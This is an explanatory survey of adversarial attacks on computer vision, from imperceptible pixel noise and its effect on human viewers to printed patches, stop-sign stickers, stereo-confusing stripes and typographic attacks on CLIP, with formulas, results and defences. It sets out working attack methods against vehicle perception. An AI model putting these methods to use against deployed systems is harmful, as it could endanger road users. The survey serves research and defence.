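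People made more mistakes with the aligned noise than with either control. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put the difference between aligned and upside-down noise at 4 to 9 percentage points for this design. Several of these researchers also worked on the earlier paper.

People might make extra mistakes because aligned noise covers up a dog's ears, not because they see what the attack intended. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures for which both answer choices were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. In all three pairs of classes, people chose the target class more than half the time. The perturbation budget was slightly larger in this test, at 40 steps. The preference for the target class was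 reliable among quick answers but not among slow ones.

This experiment supports the claim that noise fools people, but only when the change is visible, people see the image briefly, and they choose between two answers. Some of the effect may come from the noise hiding parts of the object. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell the cats from the dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with aligned noise and 8.9% with the control.

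Elsayed and colleagues suggested that viewing time matters because the visual cortex has many feedback connections, which have little chance to work when an image appears only briefly. The networks they used lack this feedback and pass signals forward through their layers once. Feedback may make people more resistant to attack, or people with plenty of time may be vulnerable to other noise that attacks computed on forward-only networks don't find.

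### A slight bias with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for an effect with smaller changes and no time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a given class. Asking people to name the object would have revealed little, because they would nearly always be right. But if both pictures show an omelette and the question is which looks more like a cat, the omelette gives no reason to choose either. The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, and about 390 people took part in each of three experiments.

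One experiment showed people two pictures of the same object, such as a cat. Noise made a group of networks more confident of "cat" in one picture and less confident in the other. However, the noise might have made the cat look more or less typical simply by sharpening or blurring it. Another experiment compared noise aimed at a new class with a mirror image of the same noise. The two changes were equally strong, but the unflipped noise looked more distorted. A follow-up test indicated that people were not choosing based on distortion.

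The remaining experiment addresses that worry most directly. One version of the omelette had noise aimed at "cat" and the other at "truck", and the question alternated between the two classes. People's choices changed with the question, which a general preference for the more distorted picture could not explain. However, the question makes little sense, and participants may have interpreted it in different ways.

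Averaged over the four budgets, people answered in line with the attack 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the experiment with a single class, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. With a budget of only 2 steps, people given the cat-or-truck kind of question answered in line with the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to compute the noise.

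A rate of 52% means that the noise changes about two choices in every hundred. Individuals would hardly notice that, and Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The average is reliable only because so many people took part. In a separate test, people made relatively few mistakes when naming the objects, even with 16 steps of noise. These experiments are evidence that noise of this size slightly biases people's choices but doesn't ordinarily fool them.

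People and networks also agreed only loosely about which pictures had the strongest effect. The correlation between people's bias on each picture and the bias of a network that wasn't used to compute the images was between 0.13 and 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overlap to subtle statistical patterns in photographs that both people and networks respond to. If so, people are at least somewhat sensitive to what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features.

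A further experiment suggests that those patterns may include edges. The team compared noise from a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, with noise from a self-attention network, which can compare distant parts of the picture directly. Nearly 400 people saw one version of each kind, both aimed at the same class, and reliably chose the self-attention version as more like that class. The self-attention noise contained more edges, and people tended to choose whichever picture had stronger edges in its noise, though the correlation was again weak, at 0.16.

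Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could use such noise to shift the judgements of a large population, for instance by making a politician look more trustworthy in a photograph. Their experiments tested only physical objects such as cats, trucks and bottles, so it is unknown whether noise can shift an impression of character.

### Noticing the noise

Noise could influence people whether or not they notice it. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which presents an attack on vision-language models, includes a small test of whether people notice the noise. People who knew they were looking for altered pictures marked 42% of the attacked ones as altered at a budget of 16 steps and 27.4% at 8 steps. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people marked clean pictures as altered, because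 random guessing would also catch some attacked pictures.

A second test in the same paper compares four attack methods, all with an L∞ budget of 16. Ten participants each picked, from 40 attacked pictures, the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures made with one method, 54% of those made with another, and about 30% of those made with each of the other two. Since everyone had to pick half, the percentages only rank the methods, but they show that noise with the same budget can differ a great deal in visibility. The budgets in these human experiments are therefore only a rough guide to how noticeable the changes were.

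### Noise that does change what people report

The experiments so far mostly used ordinary networks to compute the noise. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared noise from an ordinary network with noise from adversarially trained versions of the same design. The team recruited 119 people online and showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds, after which they chose from nine animal categories, including dog, bird, fish and insect. The team capped the L2 norm of the noise and adjusted the results for how often each participant pressed buttons at random.

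Noise from an adversarially trained network stopped people from reporting the original animal about 90% of the time at a budget of 30, with pixel values on a 0–1 scale. When the noise targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Noise from the ordinary network had very little effect on people at the same budget. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, did not make people choose it either.

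Gaziv and colleagues call a change of length 30 small because people can still recognise objects under random noise of that length, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart. But it is larger than the changes in most attacks on machines. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture, it alters each value by about 20 steps out of 255, and concentrated in one place, it is enough to draw something. Changes that follow the more readable gradients of an adversarially trained network tend to draw visible parts of the target animal.

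It is therefore debatable whether this noise fools people. If the noise adds enough of a bird to a picture of a dog, "bird" may be a fair answer, just as a new digit was a fair reading of the handwriting that Sharif and colleagues edited. Viewers chose from nine buttons, so their answers don't show whether they saw a bird or saw a dog with feather-like markings and thought "bird" was the best description. The experiment does show that a change too weak to affect people's answers when it is random can alter them when a suitable network guides it.

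The effect extended beyond carefully chosen photographs to starting pictures taken from the internet and social media, with people choosing the target 55% of the time. Display times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect didn't depend on an especially brief glimpse. This is some evidence for Elsayed and colleagues' suggestion that people may be vulnerable to noise that ordinary networks don't find, although 800 milliseconds is still far from unlimited viewing.

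It still took about twice as strong a change to disrupt people as to disrupt a second adversarially trained network by the same amount. Gaziv and colleagues tested mainly one network design, and some pictures in their analysis had answers from only two people. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) draws the same distinction between adversarially trained and ordinary networks, using fMRI brain scans of human regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes.

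### Guessing what the machine would say

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people. They told participants that a machine had labelled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. Several experiments used "fooling images" from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). These are meaningless patterns or coloured static that a network labels with high confidence as familiar objects. The other experiments used altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a computed texture.

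In the simplest experiment, people saw a pattern with two labels, the machine's and a random one. They chose the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone reported that similarly high percentages of participants beat chance in the other experiments, including one in which they asked "What is this?" and offered 48 labels.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that this way of counting exaggerates the agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random matches the machine once on average. Anyone with two or more matches counts as above chance, and Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those with exactly one. Among blindfolded participants, about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one, so the method would report 26 + 37/2,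 or about 45%, in agreement with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the average share of pictures on which people and machine agreed:

| What people chose between | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Pattern: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Pattern: 48 labels, guessing the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
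| Pattern: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: eight pictures to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with a noisy corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Object with a computed texture: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Every average is above chance, so people see something in the images. But none of the 335 people in the analysis of the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on half or more of the pictures. Much of the agreement came from a few pictures, such as one labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chainlink fence. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures.

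Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were eliminating labels that didn't fit a picture's colour or general shape, so they offered people four labels for each of ten patterns. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared some visible feature with the pattern, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The researchers chose these alternatives by eye to make the task hard, but the network had all 1,000 ImageNet labels to choose from and still gave its choice more than 99% confidence.

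The result also depended on the picture. Nguyen and colleagues had produced several patterns for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked a separate group which looked most and least like the named object. New participants guessed the machine's label well above chance for the most similar patterns and below chance for the least similar, though the network was equally confident about both. The team also computed new patterns of static to fool ImageNet networks, and people did no better than chance on any of them. Patterns that fooled at least nine of ten networks were no easier for people to identify.

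Together, the two papers support a modest version of the claim about guessing. People can often rule out implausible labels and sometimes see why a machine chose its label, if the picture contains visible features and someone supplies the options. This is not evidence that they see the object. Zhou and Firestone draw a similar distinction when they compare the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog but does not appear to be one. A network with a fixed list of labels cannot express that difference.

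They also doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, and suggested that people's eyes may be too weak to detect such faint noise. If so, the example would reveal little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that weak eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because people fail to identify many pictures whose features are clearly visible. Experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues complicate both positions, because they found that changes of 2 steps have some effect on people. The eye therefore registers part of the noise, but people give it far less weight than networks do.

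### Meaningless pictures with confident labels

In a fooling image, the network confidently identifies an object where people see none, which is the reverse of the usual pixel-noise attack. Nguyen and colleagues made most of theirs with an evolutionary search. A program starts with a set of pictures, changes one at random, and keeps the result if the network gives it a higher score for some label than any earlier picture. After thousands of repetitions, the program has the highest-scoring picture found for each label. The search needs the network's scores but not its gradients, though the team also used gradients to make some fooling images.

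The program varied the pictures in two ways. One changed pixel values independently, which produced static. The other evolved a small formula that calculated each pixel's colour from its position, so one change could affect the whole picture and create symmetry or repetition. Both methods quickly fooled a network trained on MNIST digits. Within 50 generations, the first method had produced static for each digit that the network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

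AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across 1,000 labels was 21.59%, although for 45 labels it gave a picture at least 99% confidence. With the formula-based patterns, the median reached 88.11% after only 5,000 generations.

Many of these patterns contain a recognisable fragment of the object. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The search rewards whatever separates one label from the others, so the rest of the object need not appear. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the network's confidence slightly, which suggests that the network was adding up evidence from parts whether or not they formed a plausible whole. Softmax contributes to the problem because a confidence of 99% means only that one label scored far above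 the rest, which can happen even when the picture does not resemble a photograph of anything.

Nguyen and colleagues added an extra label for fooling images and retrained the network. On MNIST, the retrained network learned to recognise the old fooling images, but a new search found others that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

### The right label on an unrecognisable picture

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, starts from a photograph that a network classifies correctly and alters it until people can no longer recognise it, while the network keeps its original answer. He first proposed such attacks in 2022, and the newer paper measures how far people and networks diverge on them. For an original picture x with the correct label y, the altered picture x′ has to satisfy:

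D(x, x′) > ε_l and f(x′) = y

D is the distance between the two pictures, f(x′) is the network's answer, and ε_l is the minimum size of the change. Both conditions reverse those of an ordinary attack, which sets a maximum size and looks for a different answer.

The method resembles projected gradient descent, but with a minimum size for the change instead of a maximum. At each step, the program moves the picture in the direction that lowers the loss on the correct label, which keeps the network confident. If the change is still shorter than the minimum, the program stretches it to that length. For example, it would multiply a change with an L2 length of 7 by 8/7 to meet a minimum of 8. The longest changes Borji used on CIFAR-10 had a length of about 16, or about 74 steps out of 255 for every pixel value if spread evenly.

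The network under attack, a ResNet-18, kept the correct label on 100% of the altered pictures with almost complete confidence. Borji analysed only pictures that met this condition, but nearly all of them did. To estimate whether the pictures were still recognisable, he gave them to a VGG-11, a separately trained network of another design. This is a proxy for human recognition and the paper's main measure. He also ran a pilot with five people, who made 260 judgements in total and could answer "cannot tell". For comparison, he added random Gaussian noise of exactly the same length to each photograph. The percentages are the share of pictures given the correct label:

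| Minimum L2 length | Attacked network | VGG-11, computed change | VGG-11, random noise | Five people, computed change | Five people, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 100% | 93% | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 54% | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 15% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% | 5% |

The VGG-11's accuracy fell to about 49% with the computed change, but random noise reduced it much faster. Borji concludes that the amount of signal the change destroys doesn't fully explain the gap between the two networks. He suggests that when a change must preserve the network's answer, part of its length has to lie in directions that leave the object recognisable, while random noise doesn't have this restriction.

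The evidence supports that conclusion for the VGG-11 but not yet for people. With random noise of length 5, the VGG-11 was 20% accurate and the five people were 50% accurate, so the proxy is far more sensitive to random noise than they are. At a length of 16, the VGG-11 recognised nearly half of the pictures with the computed change, while the people recognised 8%. Borji acknowledges that the difference between computed and random changes was small among the people and within the margin of error. The pilot is better evidence for the main gap, because even five people are enough to show that most viewers can't name pictures that the attacked network labels with complete confidence.

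Borji also compared the attack with random noise on larger photographs, using CLIP as another proxy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. At the longest change, with a minimum of 100, CLIP recognised 33% of the pictures with the computed change and 61% of those with random noise. The attack therefore left ImageNet pictures less recognisable than random noise did, at least as CLIP measures it, whereas on CIFAR-10 it left them more recognisable.

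An adversarially trained ResNet-18 resisted ordinary PGD on 45% of pictures but resisted the new attack on none. Compressing the pictures as JPEGs reduced the attack's success rate only to 99%, and randomly resizing and padding them had no effect. Across the defences, resistance to ordinary pixel noise was almost uncorrelated with resistance to this attack (−0.02). This makes sense because adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its answer, and the new attack exploits the network's tendency to keep its answer under enormous changes.

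Common warning systems also fail to catch the attack. One that looks for low confidence flagged none of the CIFAR-10 pictures, because the network was confident about all of them. Borji also tried a detector that measures how far the network's internal representation of a picture lies from those of ordinary photographs. It flagged every altered picture while wrongly flagging about 5% of clean ones. But when he changed the attack to minimise that distance too, detection fell to zero, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

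The altered pictures are often specific to the network that produced them. At a minimum length of 12, VGG-11 still correctly labeled half of the pictures computed on ResNet-18. On ImageNet, a second network correctly labeled only about a tenth at a length of 30. Disagreement between two different networks might therefore be a warning sign, but not if an attacker computes the picture on both.

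## Stickers, patches and pasted objects

An attacker who doesn't need to hide can change one small part of a picture as much as they like and leave the rest alone. Pixel noise, by contrast, can cover the whole picture but is usually limited to slight changes. Altering one small part also suits the physical world, where anyone can put up a sticker but nobody can slightly shift every pixel of a street scene.

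Changing a small area of a picture can be enough to change a network's answer. In the earlier example with weights of 0.01 and −0.01, faint noise across a whole photograph moved the score by 11.8. If the attacker instead pushes every value in 5% of a mid-grey picture to its minimum or maximum, about 7,500 values change by half their range, and the score can move by about 38.

### A patch that works in any scene

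In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues computed a sticker that makes classifiers output "toaster". Given a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table, the network VGG16 output "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the printed sticker on the table, the network output "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Pixel noise usually works only on the picture it was made for. To make a patch that works in any scene, the program repeatedly pastes the current patch into a random photograph at a random place, size and rotation. It then uses the gradient to adjust the patch's own pixels so that the target label becomes more likely. The patch it is looking for is the p that maximises:

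average over x, t and l of [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here x is a photograph, l a location, t a transformation such as a rotation, and ŷ the target label. A is the operation that pastes the transformed patch into the photograph. Athalye and others had developed this approach, called expectation over transformation, for 3D-printed objects such as a turtle that networks labelled "rifle". Averaging over transformations also explains why the patch still works after printing. A detail that works only at one exact size or angle adds little to the average, so the search favours patterns that still work when the camera moves.

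Brown and colleagues tested patches on five ImageNet networks, pasting each size of patch at random places in 400 test photographs. A patch they computed on four of the networks also worked on the fifth, but a patch has to be fairly large to work so generally. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, worked much less well than the computed patches. They also tried the printed sticker on a commercial phone app whose network they had not used, where it had some effect only when it filled a significant fraction of the image. They advise anyone printing the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

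"Adversarial Patch" attributes the effect to how people label training photographs. A photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to report the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. The paper therefore predicts that a detector, which finds and labels each object separately, will report a toaster where the patch is and still find the banana.

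Because the patch doesn't depend on the scene, one person can compute it and others can print it. Researchers can also share patches, and *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides a ready-made set for testing classifiers.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers that make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. A car's camera sees a sign from constantly changing distances and angles. The team therefore photographed real signs under many conditions, and added artificial variations in cropping and brightness. Their program searched for the stickers that minimised:

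λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)

δ is the change to the sign, and the mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. The constant λ sets the penalty for large changes. Tᵢ rotates and scales the stickers to match the sign in photograph xᵢ, f is the classifier, and J is the loss for the target label y*. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the stickers, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours, so a colour that matches any of them adds nothing.

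The team first computed a change over the whole sign to decide where to put the stickers. They penalised the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to concentrate the change in a few places. They took these places to be the sign's weak spots, moved the mask there and computed the stickers again.

They built two classifiers to attack. One, trained on 17 common American signs, got 91% of its test pictures right. The other, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, got 95.7% right. The still photographs came from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. For the moving test, the team drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, filming with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. The percentages are the share of images that received the attacker's chosen label:

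| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Still photographs | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster of a sign with faint changes | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stickers in abstract blocks | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers in abstract blocks | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti lettering failed in five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign, where an approaching car should already have braked. A majority vote over several frames would also be wrong if 85% of the frames were misclassified.

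However, the team cropped each picture by hand to match the pictures used to compute the stickers. With looser, partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the abstract stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The American classifier gave a wrong label of some kind in 90% of cases and the German one in 100%, and a car that mistakes a stop sign for any other sign may not stop.

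A vehicle must also detect the sign before classifying it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues showed in 2017 that these stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues responded that an improved version of their method fooled one detector, YOLO.

### Why people see the sticker and ignore it

People can easily see these stickers, but they ignore them because they recognise a sticker as a separate object stuck on the sign and know that graffiti doesn't change what a stop sign means. A classifier that has only learned to match pictures with labels has no rule for ignoring stickers, so the sticker's contents count towards the same scores as the rest of the sign.

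Eykholt and colleagues shaped their mask like graffiti to take advantage of this, so that the stickers would "hide in the human psyche". Brown and colleagues disguised a patch as a tie-dye peace sign and found that it remained largely effective. They add that even people who notice a patch may take it for art. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes a patch disguised as a QR code.

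A disguise may not be necessary. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that requiring changes to be imperceptible makes little sense for large-scale systems, because nobody checks each picture. A disguise matters more on a public road, where it may delay someone reporting or removing the sticker.

### Everyday objects in the wrong picture

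The attacks described so far are visible, but a program designed them. Researchers have also found that pasting certain ordinary objects into a photograph can change a classifier's answer.

In 2019 Shan Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI published *Activation Atlas*, a method for seeing what a network responds to. They ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet, the classifier that mislabelled the panda, and recorded one layer's activity at a random spot in each. They arranged the recordings on a map with similar ones close together, averaged those in each small region, and generated a picture that would produce that average. People could browse the map to see what kinds of things the layer distinguished.

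Carter and colleagues also calculated how strongly each region of the map pushed the network towards a given label. When they compared "frying pan" with "wok", they saw noodles among the features that favoured "wok". Pasting a picture of noodles into a photograph of a frying pan changed the network's label to "wok". The features for "great white shark" included something like the red stitching on a baseball, possibly because the stitching resembles a shark's gums and teeth. When they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled the image "great white shark".

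Unlike pixel noise, these attacks reveal associations that a person can put into words. The noise that makes a network label a panda as a gibbon is a long list of numbers, and nobody can say what it has to do with gibbons. The noodles work because the network treats noodles as evidence of a wok, so other pictures of noodles should fool it on other frying pans. The network may have learned this association because people often photograph woks with noodles in them, and training it on more pictures of frying pans with noodles might correct the error.

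The explanation could still be wrong, because one picture of noodles might work because of its colour or its fine parallel lines. Testing the explanation requires several different pictures of noodles, and pictures of other things with the same colours and lines.

Pasted objects are usually weaker than computed patches. The photograph of a real toaster did poorly in Brown and colleagues' test, even though it showed the target object. It had to override whatever else was in a random photograph, while the noodles only had to change the network's choice between two kinds of pan. A computed patch is better for an attacker who wants the network to label any picture a toaster, but the noodles may be more useful to a developer who wants to know what the network has learned.

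In 2022, Stephen Casper and colleagues described a program that searches for these attacks systematically. It first computes artificial patches that change the network's classification from one class to another. It then compares the network's internal responses to these patches with its responses to a large collection of ordinary photographs. It selects the photographs with the most similar responses, pastes them into pictures of the original class, and checks which ones change the classification. On an ImageNet classifier, the program reproduced the earlier copy-and-paste attacks and found hundreds more.

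The program needs gradients for its first step, so the attack is no longer purely human-crafted. But the pasted object is still an ordinary photograph, and a person can usually say what it shows. The person now describes an association that the program has found, rather than thinking of one. Pasting in a word instead of an object makes a typographic attack.

### Masking the patch

Brown and colleagues warned that defences designed for small changes might not work against patches. Defences designed for patches rely on the patch covering only a limited part of the image. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes one that works with any image classifier. It assumes a maximum patch size and uses a set of masks chosen so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides all of it.

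The software classifies the picture once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, most of the masks may be leaving the patch visible, and a mask that produces a minority answer may be hiding it. The software keeps that mask in place and adds each of the other masks in turn. If the minority answer never changes, the software returns it. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

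This guarantees the correct answer for any picture that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks when no patch is present. The mask that hides the patch produces the correct answer, and a second mask doesn't change it. A wrong minority answer fails the test because one of the added masks hides the patch and restores the correct answer. On ImageNet, the guarantee held for 62.1% of test pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the image, and accuracy on untouched pictures was 83.9%.

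The proof doesn't depend on what the patch shows, so it covers a pasted baseball as well as a computed pattern, if the baseball is small enough. It doesn't extend directly to the stop sign, because covering the separate stickers would take several masks or one large enough to hide most of the sign. The defence also has to run the classifier many times on each picture, which is a drawback for a moving vehicle.

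### Stripes that confuse stereo cameras

A patch can also mislead software that estimates a quantity instead of choosing a label. *Color patch could throw self-driving vehicles off track*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a printed pattern that makes motion-estimation software register large parts of a scene as moving in the wrong direction, even when the pattern is still. The institute suggested that stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras, would have a similar weakness.

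Stereo vision is vulnerable to patterns much simpler than a computed patch. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can make an obstacle appear much closer or further away than it is. Sara Rampazzi's team at the university, working with two universities in Japan, found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The study is on the programme of the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026.

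The reason lies in how stereo cameras measure distance. Two cameras side by side see the same point at slightly different positions in their images, and the difference, called the disparity, is larger for nearer points:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ disparity

If the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels. The software finds the disparity by taking a small piece of the left image and searching the right image for the best match. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the piece matches equally well at disparities of 20, 30 and 40 pixels, which correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres.

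Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, state this ambiguity as a formula:

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s)

C is the cost, or degree of mismatch, when the software pairs pixel x with a pixel d positions away. The pattern repeats every s pixels, and n is any whole number. The software chooses the disparity d with the lowest cost, but the repeating pattern gives many disparities nearly the same low cost. The stripes remove the information that would identify the correct match, without imitating anything else. That loss of information helps explain why the problem affects both neural networks and conventional algorithms.

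Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can have the same effect without an attacker. In one test, her team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The perception system of the vehicle behind underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. According to the university's announcement, which gives no error rates, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough.

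Other results suggest that the details of the pattern matter. Xing and colleagues found that repeating a texture within a patch did not work on its own. In one example, the software estimated that a patch 7 metres away was at 7.1 metres. The edges of a small patch may give the software enough unique points to find the correct match. Adding regular gaps between the repeats made the attack effective, including on a commercial Intel RealSense depth camera, though the researchers also optimised the texture. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) builds a patch from three general properties (repeated blocks, dense holes and sharp detail) instead of optimising its pixels.

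*PatchPoison* (2026) studied a related task, reconstructing a 3D scene from many photographs. It found that checkerboards did more damage than lines or circles because their many corners produce consistent but false matches. Even at a contrast of 0.1, the checkerboard reduced the similarity between the pictures and the reconstruction from 33.0 to 17.5 decibels, roughly a sixfold increase in the typical error per pixel. Raising the contrast to 0.5 lowered the similarity only to 16.4 decibels.

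Repetition can mislead human depth perception too. In the wallpaper illusion, which David Brewster described in the nineteenth century, a person looking at a regular pattern points each eye at a different copy of the same motif. The brain combines the two copies, and the wall appears to move closer or further away. If the person's eyes are 6 centimetres apart and the wall is 2 metres away with a motif every 3 centimetres, pairing neighbouring copies would make the wall appear about 1.3 or 4 metres away. People rarely make this mistake in everyday life, probably because the edges of the wall, familiar objects and head movement help show the true distance. The stripes therefore rely on an ambiguity that also affects people, who can usually resolve it with other information.

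Rampazzi's team developed defences against the ambiguity. For conventional algorithms, they wrote software that recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, instead of just training them on more examples.

### What is known about vehicles on the road

Press reports have sometimes treated laboratory results as tests of real vehicles. Eykholt and colleagues tested their stop-sign stickers by filming the sign with a phone mounted on an ordinary car and giving the frames to classifiers they had built themselves. Digital Trends reported that the stickers could confuse the cameras in "most" autonomous vehicles and had fooled a self-driving car. "Physical" tests can resemble road conditions even less. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026)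 tested computed camouflage by projecting images onto a 3D-printed model car in near darkness.

In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car's cruise control began to accelerate. A newer version of the camera system did not misread the sign. In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published sign attacks on several commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on a particular function of one car, but overall the attacks succeeded much less often than the original papers suggested. One reason was that many of the cars keep a sign in memory after first detecting it, so an attack that hides the sign for only part of the approach may fail.

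*DoubleStar* describes an attack on stereo vision that shines light into the cameras to create false matches. The attack worked on two commercial stereo cameras and repeatedly brought a flying commercial drone to a sudden stop. Rampazzi's team used a real vehicle at the university's test site. These results show that the weakness exists in real products, but not how often it would cause an accident in traffic.

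The effect of painted stripes depends largely on a vehicle's other sensors. According to Weißenberg's *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (2026), Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other manufacturers combine several types of sensor. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, so stripes shouldn't cause the same error. A vehicle with both cameras and lidar could detect the disagreement, but it would still need a way to determine which sensor was right. Miroslav Pajic, whose work on lidar attacks appears in Duke University's *WARNING*, recommends stereo cameras as a check on falsified lidar data, but stripes on the object would make that check less reliable.

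## Misleading words written into the scene

In 2021 *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI, described individual units inside CLIP that respond to one subject in several forms. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Neuroscientists had already reported similar cells in the human brain, including one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

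If a written word activates the same unit as the thing it names, writing the word may be enough to make the model classify an image as showing that thing. Goh's team tested this by sticking a paper label that read "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack. Anyone who knows that the model responds to written words can carry it out with a pen and paper.

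### Why the word competes with the object

CLIP learned to read as a side effect of its training, which rewards it for matching each picture with its own caption. Captions on the web often repeat words that are visible in the picture. A book cover's caption usually includes the title, and a shop front's often includes the shop's name. In such cases the lettering identifies the right caption better than the objects do. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces both object recognition and text reading to this one training objective.

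Both kinds of information end up in a single vector. CLIP compares that vector with the vector of a phrase by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction and ignores their lengths:

similarity = (picture · phrase) / (|picture| × |phrase|)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the phrases "a photo of a clock" and "a photo of a taxi" point in directions at right angles, and that a clock in a photograph contributes 3 units in the "clock" direction. The picture's similarity to "clock" is then 1 and its similarity to "taxi" is 0. A note reading "taxi" placed beside the clock adds 4 units in the "taxi" direction. The length of the picture's vector becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, so its similarity to "clock" is 3/5 = 0.6 and its similarity to "taxi" is 4/5 = 0.8. The clock is as visible as before, but its score has dropped because the word has turned the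 vector toward "taxi" and therefore away from "clock".

Real similarity scores lie much closer together, but CLIP multiplies them by about 100 before applying softmax, so small gaps between scores become large gaps in probability. For example, invented scores of 0.27 for "clock" and 0.29 for "taxi" become 27 and 29, and softmax then gives "taxi" a probability of 88%.

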